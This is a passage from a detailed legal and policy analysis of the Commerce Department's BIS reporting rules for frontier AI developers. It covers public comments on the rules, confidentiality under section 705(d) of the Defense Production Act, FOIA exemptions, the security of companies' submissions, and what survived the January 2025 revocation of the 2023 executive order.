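All three trade groups also asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster that it had already reported. The legal text covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which seems to describe a single event, but the preamble requires a company to keep filing for as long as it meets the reporting requirements. If the requirement covered only that single event, a company that already owned a large cluster when the rule took effect might never have had to report it under the rule. CCIA sensibly proposed that a company describe the cluster once and afterwards only affirm that it is still operating, unless something has changed.

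### What BIS could ask

The proposed rule listed topics for BIS's questions but not the questions themselves. Three topics came from the 2023 order's requirements for developers: their work on models, the model weights and red-team testing. BIS added a fourth, other information on the safety and reliability of the models or on activities or risks that raised national security concerns, although its preamble lists all four as required by the order. BIS could also ask about other subjects, since the questions "may not be limited to" those listed. Bullock saw this flexibility as an advantage because officials would learn over time what to ask and how to interpret the answers. It also meant that companies would have to answer questions that had not yet been written. OpenAI wanted BIS to use the answers solely to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available, which is close to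 the order's stated purpose.

The four topics did not include computing clusters, even though acquiring one was enough to trigger a notification. MIRI recommended adding clusters explicitly. It also wanted BIS to ask how an operator would shut one down in an emergency. It cited a fire at a French data center where cutting off the electricity took three hours because there was no universal switch.

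Commerce never published the January survey, but SIIA's comment gives some clues about its contents. The association recommended changes to "certain domains in the survey", including the benchmarks (standard tests) that BIS used to assess a model's general performance. It also wanted less emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and questions that better reflected the limited role of outside evaluators, who usually do not decide whether a model is fit for release. The survey therefore seems to have covered all three topics. If so, it went into much more detail about companies' safety policies than the official descriptions suggested.

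SIIA's suggestion to leave room for explanation was reasonable, because a developer may put some safeguards in the finished product rather than in the model. It is in some tension with OpenAI's demand for standardized information, though a form can have both fixed questions and space for comments.

The Future of Life Institute wanted far more detail about red-team tests. Chaudhry proposed that companies submit the raw data, unusual results and anonymous profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any conflicts of interest. In his example, 100 biologists find that a model improves their ability to obtain or develop a biological weapon by 10 percent on average. Ten of them might have found an improvement of 20 percent, which a report containing only the average would hide. The argument is convincing for severe risks, where the worst result matters more than the typical one. But raw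 data from dangerous tests would itself be sensitive, and BIS would have needed biologists and security experts to use it. Chaudhry would accept the range of results where a company could not share the raw data, and this would have provided most of the benefit.

The Future of Life Institute, Palisade Research and IAPS wanted sources of information other than the companies' official answers, and all three recommended a way for employees to report concerns directly. Palisade Research also proposed quarterly interviews with staff, forecasts of when dangerous abilities would arrive, and a short summary for non-experts. An employee channel would have cost little and given BIS some protection against a misleading report, because officials reading a summary of test results are unlikely to notice what a company left out.

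Chaudhry went further and recommended a national registry of large collections of advanced chips. Chip manufacturers would report big sales, data centers would report the chips they held, and within a year sellers would have to verify chips' locations by timing a signal's round trip to them. BIS could have compared the registry with developers' reports, which would have been a stronger check than anything in the quarterly rule. But the registry was a much larger project, and Chaudhry accepted that some of the accompanying hardware requirements might exceed BIS's authority under the order.

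### Comments on the computing threshold

The Center for Data Innovation supported collecting information about the AI industry but thought computing power was the wrong trigger for reporting. It argued that some very large models pose little threat while a smaller, better model could be much more dangerous, so it wanted thresholds based on performance. It pointed to draft guidelines, published that July by Commerce's own AI Safety Institute, that assessed the risk of misuse by what a model could do. The two approaches were inconsistent, but the guidelines were meant to help developers manage their models' risks, not to give the government notice of planned training runs.

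MIRI and the Center for AI Policy therefore defended computing power as the best available trigger for now. But MIRI expected the threshold to need lowering. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25, and would not have to report.

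Mozilla and Encode Justice both proposed reviewing the thresholds every six months, whereas BIS had promised only to update them "as appropriate". Mozilla feared that an outdated threshold would catch more and more ordinary developers as large training runs became common, while Encode Justice feared that it would miss dangerous models that needed little computing power. The two groups would probably have wanted to move the threshold in opposite directions.

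## How the law kept the companies' submissions from disclosure

BIS also asked in its September Federal Register notice how it should collect and store the reports, which it called "extremely sensitive". It promised companies that everything they submitted would stay confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. Congress wrote that clause in 1950, long before email or the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The clause protected companies fairly well against disclosure by officials, but gave them almost no protection against hackers.

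### What section 705(d) forbids

The ban in the U.S. Code covers information the government obtained under section 705 if the President deems it confidential or the person who supplied it requests confidentiality. Nobody may then publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully breaks the ban faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company that willfully refuses to answer faces the same penalty.

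The President does not have to make that decision personally. The 2012 executive order that delegated the power to question industry also delegated this decision, and the Secretary of Commerce passed it to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. The person in charge of the survey also decided whether anyone else could see the answers. The clause does not require a hearing, published reasons or consultation with the company.

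The single exception, for national defense, is narrow but leaves some discretion. If a company had reported that its model could break into the control systems of power stations, the Under Secretary could reasonably have decided to warn the utilities, because protecting critical infrastructure counts as national defense under the Act. The clause does not require information released to one party to be released to everyone, so the warning could presumably have gone to the utilities alone. A report that a model gave people dangerous medical advice would have been much harder to release. The clause has no exception for consumer protection or research, or for a company whose public statements contradict its confidential ones.

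The penalty also has limits. It applies only to willful disclosure, so it would not cover an official who carelessly emailed a report to the wrong address. BIS could not prosecute a leak itself, because the Attorney General controls all litigation under the Act. The clause also gives an injured company no right to damages. A company that heard about a planned release in time could have sued under general administrative law to block it, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Chrysler v. Brown* in 1979.

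The ban did not stop a company from publishing its own plans. It also might not have covered an employee who told a newspaper about a training run, because that information would have come from the company and not from the government's files. The employee could still have faced claims under trade-secret law or an employment contract.

### Confidential but not classified

BIS's regulation defines "confidential" as describing information covered by section 705(d). The 2015 Federal Register notice that introduced it explains that this definition distinguishes the term from the classification of national security secrets. The two are easy to confuse because "Confidential" is also the lowest of the three levels of classified information.

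Officials classify information when its release could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read it, and they have to use approved rooms and computers. Section 705(d) requires none of these restrictions, so a BIS analyst without a clearance could have read a developer's training plans at an ordinary desk.

These protections may have been too loose for some of the material. MIRI argued that BIS should treat certain algorithmic secrets as it would weapons designs, giving the example of a method that lets AI systems learn much faster. It proposed three tiers of confidentiality. The highest would cover those secrets and probably also the location of model weights and cybersecurity details. Test results could go to selected agencies and trusted partners, and low-risk general information could circulate more freely. Section 705(d) has only one tier,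 so BIS would have had to create the others through its own handling rules.

### How BIS made every answer confidential

Under section 702.3 of BIS's rules (Code of Federal Regulations, *Confidential information*, 2015), BIS deems every survey answer confidential as soon as a company submits it. The company does not have to request confidentiality, though it may. BIS admitted in 2015 that such a request was likely to be redundant, but kept the option because the statute provides for both BIS's deeming and a company's request.

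A cautious company might still have asked BIS to keep its answers confidential, because BIS can amend its own regulation and a later Under Secretary might decide to stop deeming some kinds of answer confidential. Even then, the statute would bar disclosure of anything a company had asked BIS to protect.

The proposed section on quarterly AI reports, 702.7, had no confidentiality clause of its own. BIS wrote in the preamble that section 702.3 would cover everything submitted under the new rule. But section 702.3 protects information submitted "in response to a survey", which the regulation defines as a questionnaire or other request for information that supports a study. A company's answers to BIS's detailed questions fit that definition. The quarterly notification fits it less well, because the company would send it on a fixed date before BIS had asked anything. The notification would also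 contain the most commercially valuable fact, that the company planned a large training run.

A court would probably have accepted BIS's reading, and a company could have removed the doubt by requesting confidential treatment in one sentence of its email. BIS could have removed the doubt for all companies by mentioning notifications in the rule.

### Requests from the public under FOIA

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has told companies for years that their survey answers are not subject to disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Its *Strategic Materials Survey* page, which collects older notices on rare earths, the space industry and military electronics, repeats the assurance several times without naming an exemption. Two of FOIA's nine exemptions might apply.

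Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. To qualify, that statute must either leave officials no discretion about withholding or, as FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3* explains, set "particular criteria" for withholding or refer to particular types of information. A statute passed after October 2009 must also explicitly cite Exemption 3, but section 705(d) predates that requirement.

The government lost a case about very similar wording. In 1975 the American Jewish Congress asked the Commerce Department for the reports that exporters had to file when a foreign country asked them to join a boycott of a country friendly to the United States. Commerce supplied statistics but withheld the reports, citing a clause in the Export Administration Act of 1969. The clause protected information that officials deemed confidential or that the submitter asked them to protect, unless withholding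 it was contrary to the national interest. In *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps* (1978), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the clause did not qualify under Exemption 3.

The clause left officials some discretion. It also covered anything Commerce collected under the whole export law, so Congress had not singled out a particular type of information. The court thought "national interest" was too vague a criterion to guide anyone. It contrasted the clause with a provision of the Atomic Energy Act that Congress had regarded as specific enough.

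| Law | When officials may release information | Status under Exemption 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Act of 1969 | Withholding is contrary to the national interest | Did not qualify |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Publication poses no undue risk to the common defense and security | Cited as specific enough |
| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Withholding is contrary to the interest of the national defense | Not at issue in *Kreps* |

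Section 705(d) has the same problems with discretion and scope as the export clause, because the President may release information and the ban covers anything the government obtains under section 705. Its criterion, "national defense", is better because it is more definite than the export clause's "national interest", and it resembles the wording in the Atomic Energy Act.

The resemblance between Section 705(d) and the Atomic Energy Act is partly superficial. The Act directs officials to look for a particular harm from publishing, while Section 705(d) directs them to look for harm from withholding information and never identifies what Congress feared from publication. The D.C. Circuit wanted a formula that would let an official recognize "the hazard that Congress foresaw". BIS would have had a reasonable argument under Exemption 3, but a court might have rejected it.

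Congress replaced the export clause with a more specific one in 1979, and Commerce then had more success in court. In the D.C. Circuit case *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), a group that tracks nuclear proliferation had asked for detailed export data. Commerce released totals but withheld much of the detail under Exemption 3. The court upheld the withholding because of what it called a "unique statutory framework" for keeping export data confidential, so the decision gives little support for withholding records under section 705(d).

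### The exemption for business information

Exemption 4 is a better fit. It covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person and that is privileged or confidential, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*. Courts used to ask whether release would seriously harm the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each store received in food-stamp payments.

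The Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. AI developers guard their training plans closely, and section 702.3 gives an explicit assurance of privacy. The plans, computing totals and security measures would all have qualified fairly easily.

Developers publish some red-team results when they release a model. Those results are no longer private, but the unpublished ones would have kept their protection. Similarly, anyone can see a huge new data center in Tennessee, but the number of chips in its computing cluster may still be secret.

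CCIA wanted the quarterly rule to state that the reports were exempt from disclosure under FOIA, and SIIA (2024) asked BIS to clarify whether they were. BIS could not have created an exemption by regulation, because Exemption 3 requires a statute. The statement would still have been useful under Exemption 4 as a further assurance that the government would keep the reports private.

Neither exemption fits the blank questionnaire that BIS sent to AI developers in January 2024. BIS wrote the questions, so it did not obtain them from a company under section 705 or any other law. A requester would have had a good case for getting the form, and probably BIS's definitions and instructions too. The case for getting the list of recipients is harder to make, because the list would reveal which companies BIS thought were planning very large models.

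### Whether Congress could see the reports

Section 705(d) does not mention Congress, but it once had a second paragraph that did. Congress added that paragraph in 1953 to protect the files of the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency that was closing down, and struck it in 1992. The paragraph barred officials from disclosing those files "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress, its committees and the Department of Justice.

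This history can be used to argue either that the remaining text bars disclosure to Congress or that it doesn't. The 1953 paragraph named Congress as an exception, which suggests that giving files to a committee counts as disclosure and is barred unless the law permits it. But the paragraph also specified that it covered other agencies, which suggests that a plain ban on disclosure is aimed at the public. The repeal is weak evidence either way, because by 1992 the paragraph concerned the papers of an agency that had been gone for decades.

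A closer precedent is the 1975 dispute over the boycott reports, which a House subcommittee subpoenaed from Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton. Morton refused, citing the same export clause that the court later considered in *Kreps*, and the Attorney General backed him. The subcommittee voted to hold Morton in contempt, and within a month he handed over the reports on terms that kept them from the public, so no judge ruled on the legal question.

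Congress then settled the matter for export records in its *Export Administration Act of 1979* (1979), which provides that nothing in it authorizes withholding information from Congress. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which governs reviews of foreign takeovers, similarly exempts companies' filings from FOIA by name but expressly lets Congress see them. Congress never added such language to section 705(d). A lawyer for BIS could have argued that the difference was deliberate, but it more likely arose because nobody had fought over industrial surveys.

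Courts have generally been reluctant to treat disclosure to a congressional committee as disclosure to the public. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the D.C. Circuit allowed the Federal Trade Commission to give a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential gas reserve figures. A committee that subpoenaed the AI reports would probably have obtained them eventually. An individual member who wrote a letter would have had much less leverage. Companies had some reason to worry about disclosure to either, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings, including reading a secret aloud.

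### Other agencies and allied governments

BIS does not seem to think that section 705(d) stops it from working with other agencies. It carries out many surveys jointly, and it told companies in its notice on strategic materials that the "resulting dataset and report" would help agencies in the Department of Defense plan their purchases. The 2023 order also required developers to report to "the Federal Government", not only to Commerce. Sharing a report on biological risks with the Department of Energy's laboratories would have been consistent with both BIS's practice and the order's wording.

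Sharing a developer's submission with an agency that wanted to take the developer to court would have been more doubtful. The developer might have objected that the government was using an industry survey to gather evidence for another purpose, and no rule specified which kinds of sharing were allowed.

Several nonprofits wanted BIS to set out how it would share the companies' reports. METR asked for guidelines on sharing information inside and outside the agency. MIRI thought that results of tests for dangerous abilities should go to Commerce's AI Safety Institute. IAPS went furthest, suggesting that BIS might become a clearing house that sorted reports on safety and security and passed them to whoever needed them. It suggested that BIS could avoid a separate decision about every report by tagging those on a particular issue and sending them to particular recipients for a set period.

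This would have made the reports much more useful, because BIS is a trade and export agency and had few specialists in pathogens or software exploits. It would also have put copies in more places. A clearing house that served outside organizations would probably have needed the Under Secretary to make national defense determinations, perhaps for whole categories of reports at a time.

Section 705, BIS's survey regulation and the proposed rule have no provision for sharing reports with foreign governments. The Under Secretary could have shared a report with Britain, for example, by determining that withholding it was contrary to the interest of US national defense. Such a determination would have been plausible, because the Act counts some assistance to foreign nations as national defense. Section 721, by contrast, has explicitly allowed the government since 2018 to share takeover filings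 with allies and partners when national security requires it, subject to confidentiality rules.

Developers could always give the same information to an allied government themselves. This was probably easier for test results, because it needed no legal determination and the company could explain its methods.

### Spies and hackers

Legal confidentiality does not prevent theft. Under the quarterly rule, companies would have notified BIS of their plans by writing to an ordinary email address. BIS had long collected information this way, and its older survey notices asked companies to email a completed Excel file. Email is a poor way to collect the training plans and security arrangements of every leading American AI developer, even if it may be tolerable for a titanium supplier's employment figures.

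In mid-2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins to email accounts at several organizations. They read messages at the State and Commerce departments, including those of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The breach was a warning to Commerce that hackers could read its email without any mistake by its staff, because Microsoft ran the email service.

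SIIA described a related weakness in the common practice of sending an encrypted attachment in one message and its password in another. This works if an intruder intercepts only one of the messages, but an intruder with access to the mailbox has both. SIIA wanted BIS to keep the reports in an isolated system with strict access controls and limits on copying data out. It mentioned as a possible model the online portal where software suppliers file security statements with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

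METR was willing to keep email but wanted end-to-end encryption. BIS would publish a key for encrypting messages and keep the matching decryption key secret. The 2023 hackers would have found only unreadable text, as long as BIS kept the secret key outside the mailbox. METR also recommended automated defenses against phishing, in which an attacker tricks staff into giving up their logins.

Even when an email is encrypted, common systems leave the sender, the date and often the subject line readable. With so few companies reporting, a spy could have learned quite a lot from a first message from a new sender in mid-April. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements* suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform, which would have avoided most of this problem and been easier for companies to use.

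The commenters disagreed more about how much BIS should collect. SIIA and CCIA wanted it to collect only what it needed, sensibly arguing that information it never collected could not be stolen from it. MIRI accepted that a leak would be a serious liability but did not think sensitivity justified weak reporting. It wanted BIS to ask for a good deal more, including how companies vet employees and which people with access to secrets had recently left. Those answers would help a foreign intelligence service find people to recruit, so BIS would need something close to a classified system if it collected them.

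BIS never issued a final rule, so it never had to choose among these proposals. It had sent the first survey nearly eight months before its September request for advice, so it presumably already held sensitive answers when it asked how to store them.

### Why totals would have hidden very little

BIS normally protects confidentiality by publishing totals. In its notice to space companies, it promised that public reports would never identify a particular organization. This approach works with hundreds or thousands of respondents but works badly with at most 15 AI companies, because rivals in a group that small know a lot about each other.

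The easiest case is a total for two companies, because each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Larger groups leak information more slowly. Take these invented totals for planned training runs, assuming that each company plans one run:

| Quarter | Companies reporting | Combined operations |
|---|---|---|
| April | 4 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| July | 5 | 2.0 × 10^27 |

If the press has just reported that a fifth company bought a large cluster, readers will guess that its run accounts for the extra 8 × 10^26 operations, and they will be right if no other company's plans have changed. A company planning a run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations can subtract that from the July figure and learn that its four rivals together plan only 5 × 10^26, so its run is at least three times as large as any of theirs.

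Statistical agencies avoid revealing an individual respondent's data by withholding a total when there are too few respondents or when one of them dominates it. Such rules might have left BIS almost nothing to publish about AI developers' training runs. BIS could still have released broad ranges after a delay. For example, a statement in 2026 that between five and ten companies had reported large runs in 2024 would have given the public more information than BIS ever did and been of little use to a competitor.

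BIS could have reported results that do not involve amounts, for example that most respondents tested whether their models could help with biological weapons, or that several had no plan for stolen model weights. However, a result that applied to "all respondents" or "no respondents" would reveal the answer of every company known to have taken part.

### What would have protected the cloud reports

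The cloud rule's reports on foreign customers would have had different protections, because IEEPA has no equivalent of section 705(d). The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to put the rule in part 7 of Commerce's regulations, which already had a confidentiality section for reviews of foreign technology. That section kept nonpublic submissions from public release unless the law required their disclosure. Its wording covered anything filed under part 7, so it would apparently have applied to the cloud reports too.

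The rule for foreign developers renting machines in the United States was more flexible than section 705(d). It let Commerce share submissions with congressional committees, other agencies and allied governments without first deciding that secrecy harmed national defense. Commerce might therefore have given the British government the plans of a British developer renting machines in Virginia, while section 705(d) made it difficult to share an American developer's plans in the same way.

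Under FOIA, Exemption 4 would have covered most of the commercial details, and the personal privacy exemption would probably have protected the names of individual owners. The Trade Secrets Act would have deterred leaks. This criminal law forbids federal officials to disclose trade secrets and other business information without legal authority, and offenders can lose their jobs and spend up to a year in prison. It applied to the AI developers' reports too, adding to the protection that section 705(d) gave them.

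Most of the information about foreign customers would not have reached Commerce, because cloud companies would have kept the identity records themselves. Trump's 2021 order required Commerce's rules to include ways of limiting outsiders' access to those records. A customer's privacy would have depended mainly on the security of its cloud provider and any reseller it used.

### The case for secrecy

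The government can force a company to answer but cannot easily make it volunteer useful detail. A company's lawyers will write accurate answers that tell the government little of use if they expect those answers to be published. CCIA, a trade group, argued that protecting the reports would build trust between BIS and the industry. The group represents companies that benefit from confidentiality, but its argument is plausible, particularly for plans that might change and security weaknesses that a company has not yet fixed.

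Confidentiality mattered even more for red-team testing, because the 2023 order required developers to report the results of any tests they ran, but did not require them to run any. If the results had been public, a company that tested thoroughly for dangerous abilities would have attracted bad press that it could have avoided by not testing. Confidential reporting greatly reduced this disincentive.

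A public notice that one developer planned a training run several times larger than any before it might also have sped up competition by pushing others to match it. A full public list of clusters, with their locations and defenses, would have helped saboteurs.

These arguments are good reasons to keep plans, weaknesses and raw test results secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold old information, BIS's own questions or the fact that a well-known company had filed a report.

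### The case against it

Because the submissions were confidential, nobody outside the government could compare what a company told BIS with what it told everyone else. A developer could have publicly called its model safe while reporting worrying test results to BIS. BIS might have noticed, but it had no duty to act and no power to delay the model's release.

A company's own researchers were the people best placed to catch a misleading report. Chaudhry pointed out that they might disagree with how a report presented their findings and fear retaliation for saying so internally. The confidential channel he proposed could have worked within section 705(d). The clause protects anyone who supplies information and asks for confidentiality, so it could arguably have covered an employee as well as an employer. But employees would first have had to know what their company had told BIS, and most of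 them probably would not have known.

Outsiders also could not tell whether BIS read the companies' answers carefully, asked follow-up questions or warned anyone about what it found. Commerce's inspector general could have examined this. A BIS official who thought the agency was ignoring a danger would have taken a risk by going to the press, because federal whistleblower law generally does not protect a public disclosure that a statute specifically prohibits, and section 705(d) is probably such a statute. The official could still have gone safely to the inspector general.

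Confidentiality also made the reports less useful as evidence for policy. Congress was debating thresholds, licensing and testing in 2024, and BIS held some of the only systematic information about how many companies such rules would affect and what those companies were already doing.

Under an eventual compromise on the boycott reports, those that exporters filed after 7 October 1976 were open to the public, but Commerce could withhold certain proprietary details if releasing them would put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Under a similar arrangement for AI, BIS could have published who had reported and when, while keeping the plans and test results secret. BIS could not have adopted this arrangement by changing section 702.3 alone. Section 705(d) would still have protected anything that a company asked BIS to keep confidential, so a general rule of openness would have needed an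 act of Congress.

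## The January 2025 revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) canceled it as part of a list of 78 Biden orders and memoranda. The stated reasons cover the list as a whole and concern diversity programs, the border and climate policy. AI appears only in the title of the 2023 order.

Three days later, in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump gave reasons specific to AI. He wrote that the country needed AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that some existing policies were barriers to innovation. The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The next day, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, described the order as short, with a clear goal, and said it built on the first-day repeal.

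These reasons fit the reporting duty poorly. Quarterly reports would have cost large developers very little, and no company would have had to wait for permission to train a model. The duty's closest connection to ideology was the quarterly rule's definition of red-team testing, which included searching for "discriminatory outputs". Trump's complaints apply more naturally to other parts of the 2023 order, such as those on discrimination and workers' rights.

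Critics had attacked the legal basis of the reporting duty well before the revocation, but not everyone wanted it revoked. The law firm Hinckley Allen, in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, had interpreted the order and the quarterly rule as official recognition that advanced models posed significant security risks. None of the leading developers that commented on the quarterly rule had objected to mandatory reporting in principle, so the revocation went further than they had asked.

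### The duty to report

The revocation ended both the instruction to Commerce to collect reports and the interim thresholds. A developer that started planning a very large training run on 21 January 2025 had nothing to file unless BIS sent it a new survey.

Even after the revocation, the government could in theory have prosecuted a company for willfully refusing to answer BIS's January 2024 survey. The 2023 order put no duty directly on companies, so the duty to answer came from the survey and section 705 of the Act. Section 706 preserves prosecutions for offenses committed before an order or power under the Act ended. There is no sign that any company refused, and an administration that had just abandoned the policy was unlikely to prosecute.

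The reporting duty ended in January 2025, and Grok-3, the first publicly known model above the threshold, came out the following month. Public sources don't show whether BIS knew about Grok-3's training run or surveyed developers again after January 2024.

Trump also ordered two reviews of what agencies had done under the 2023 order. The first order required the heads of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review actions taken under everything on the list. The second required the President's advisers on science, AI and national security to conduct a similar review for AI alone. Agencies then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" anything that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. If that took time, they had to grant any available exemptions in the meantime. The second order required two budget office memoranda to be revised within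 60 days, but it did not name the AI survey or either proposed rule. Neither review appears to have produced a published decision about AI reporting.

Both orders also say that they do not impair "the authority granted by law" to an agency. Presidents put this clause in most executive orders, but it matters here because Congress granted the power to question industry, and Trump revoked only one instruction to use it.

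### The quarterly rule

Comments on the quarterly rule closed on 11 October 2024. Hinckley Allen counted only 50 comments and expected a final rule "in the coming months". The administration changed just over three months later, before BIS had finished the rule.

eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of the commerce regulations, confirms this. On 20 July 2026 the part on industrial surveys still ran from section 702.1 to section 702.6. The quarterly rule would have been section 702.7.

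BIS could still legally have issued the rule after the revocation. Its proposed text cited three authorities: the Act, the 2012 order that delegates the survey power, and the 2023 order. The revocation left the first two in place. The text also contained its own thresholds and its own definition of a dual-use foundation model, so the rule would still have been complete if BIS had removed the reference to the 2023 order.

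BIS would still have needed a new explanation for the rule. It had justified the rule partly as a way to carry out an order that had since been revoked, and its estimate of how many companies would have to report was made when no publicly known model had crossed the threshold. A court would probably have expected BIS to update both, and perhaps to ask for comments again. The larger obstacle was political, since officials had instructions to remove barriers to AI development and the rule would have added paperwork.

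### The cloud rule

The revocation removed only part of the cloud rule's basis. The rule's reporting requirement for AI training came from Biden's order, but its customer identity checks came from Trump's January 2021 order, which he left in place. The rule's purpose clause cites both orders.

The national emergency behind the rule also survived. On 17 March 2025 Trump reported the revocation to Congress in a letter published as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He wrote that the emergency, declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, "remains in effect". Such an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the President renews it, so the letter shows only that it was in effect that spring.

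BIS could therefore have used the 2021 order to finish the rules on identity checks, reseller duties and special measures, and dropped section 7.308 on AI training. Keeping section 7.308 would have been harder, because the 2021 order does not mention training runs. Trump could have issued a new instruction under IEEPA requiring reports of them, but there is no sign that he did.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy of the rule from March 2025. A proposed rule has no legal force, so this one imposes no duties today.

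Other controls on cloud computing changed soon afterwards. On 14 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 export control, and would not enforce it in the meantime. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025), by a lawyer at Sheppard Mullin, describes this as discarding a flawed but useful rule before replacing it, and concludes that, once the rescission was official, no US export control would stop a cloud company from renting computing power to Chinese AI developers. Under the cloud rule, BIS would at least have known who the large customers were. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since closed part of the gap, for data centers overseas.

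### Whether Commerce withdrew the proposals

Commerce does not appear to have published a withdrawal notice for either proposal. Agencies are not required to publish one, and abandoned proposals can stay open for years.

The other place to look is the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of rules in progress. Each edition also lists rules that agencies have withdrawn since the last one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's 2026 summary of Commerce's entries, lists neither proposal as pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn.

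This is weak evidence. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so a survey of American AI developers might not belong in it. The cloud rule fits such a list better, and its absence suggests that Commerce is no longer working on it. But if Commerce had recorded a withdrawal in a 2025 edition, the 2026 edition would not repeat it.

Commerce's plans are consistent with this. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three main rules for BIS: one to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, one on copper tariffs and one on drone exports. The statement is an imperfect guide to what survived January 2025, because it says that Commerce seeks public input "consistent with Executive Order 14094", which Trump had revoked in the same list as the AI order.

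### Sending a new survey

The survey program continued almost unchanged. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice of 28 August 2025, asked the White House budget office to extend the general approval for mandatory industry surveys. For legal authority, it cited section 705 and two executive orders, from 1988 and 2012, but not the 2023 order.

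The statement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed with that request lists five assessments conducted under the approval since the last extension, including a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment". The entry has no date, but it is almost certainly the January 2024 survey. BIS had therefore used its ordinary approval for the AI questions, which it had left unclear in 2024. Under Trump, BIS listed the survey beside studies of flu vaccines and older chips and did not suggest that it had been improper.

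A President could therefore seek new answers from AI developers without a new rule or executive order. Section 705 does not require a regulation, and the 2012 order already delegates the authority to Commerce. BIS could follow its usual survey procedure, as it apparently did in January 2024, and that would be just as lawful under Trump. His second order requires agencies to review actions taken under the 2023 order, which would not include a new survey. The second order also lists national security as one purpose of AI dominance, which would give officials a reason to conduct a survey.

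The general approval might not easily cover surveys of AI developers. BIS says its surveys mostly ask about employment, finances, supply chains and research, with "a few non-standard questions" in some cases. For AI developers, nearly all the useful questions are non-standard. The budget office evidently accepted this once, but a company that wanted to resist could argue that a long form about dangerous abilities needed its own approval and a public comment period.

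A survey also does less than the quarterly rule would have. It reaches only the companies BIS thinks to ask, whereas the rule would have covered any developer that met its terms, including one BIS had never heard of. A survey also collects information only once. BIS could send a new one every three months, but a company might then object that BIS had created a permanent reporting duty without going through rulemaking.

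### The answers BIS already had

The companies' answers remained protected after the revocation. Section 705(d) protects information "obtained under this section", with no time limit and no mention of any executive order, so the protection depends on how the government got the information. The regulation that deems every survey answer confidential was also still in force in July 2026.

The ban applies to "any person", so it still binds officials who left the government in January 2025. A former BIS analyst who joined an AI company and described a rival's 2024 training plans would risk prosecution.

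Some critics said that section 705 never authorized the AI survey. If a court had agreed, someone could have argued that BIS had not obtained the companies' answers "under this section", and that the section's secrecy clause, the strongest protection for those answers, did not cover them. The Trade Secrets Act and FOIA's exemption for business information would still have given the companies some protection.

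Current officials can read and use the answers. In the 2025 statement, BIS promises not to share survey information outside the government except as totals. This is stricter than the statute, which has an exception for national defense. The promise does not cover sharing between agencies, though using the answers to build a case against a developer would be as doubtful now as it was in 2024.

Section 705 does not require BIS to return or destroy the answers it collected. Federal records law allows an agency to destroy records only on a schedule the National Archives has approved, so officials could not have deleted the answers just because the policy had changed. BIS has not disclosed how long it keeps them, whether it still has them all, or whether anyone used them after the revocation.

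BIS says it usually finishes a report within 12 to 18 months of the request for a study. Counted from the 2023 order, that schedule would have put a report on frontier AI between October 2024 and April 2025, and the revocation came in the middle of that period. BIS normally offers respondents a public version of the report. It has published none on AI, and it is unknown whether its staff wrote one.

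The answers have lost much of their value to spies and competitors. A plan from January 2024 probably concerns a model that the company has since released, replaced or canceled. Some of the security details may still be sensitive, because buildings and network designs change more slowly than models. The answers are becoming more interesting to historians of the industry and to anyone who wants to know how developers tested their models before the first publicly known run above 10^26 operations.

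### When the Act expires

Congress had set most of the Act, including section 705, to expire on 30 September 2025. The government kept using the Act in 2026, for munitions, energy and a new mandatory survey. The powers to prioritize contracts and subsidize factories have no grace period, so their continued use implies that Congress renewed them.

Section 705(a) extends the power to collect information for two years after the Act expires. Even if Congress had let the Act lapse in September 2025 and never revived it, BIS could have kept sending surveys until 30 September 2027.

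Section 705 is itself one of the sections that expire, which complicates matters. A very literal reading, under which an expired section cannot extend itself, would leave the two-year period with no effect, and courts try to avoid such readings.

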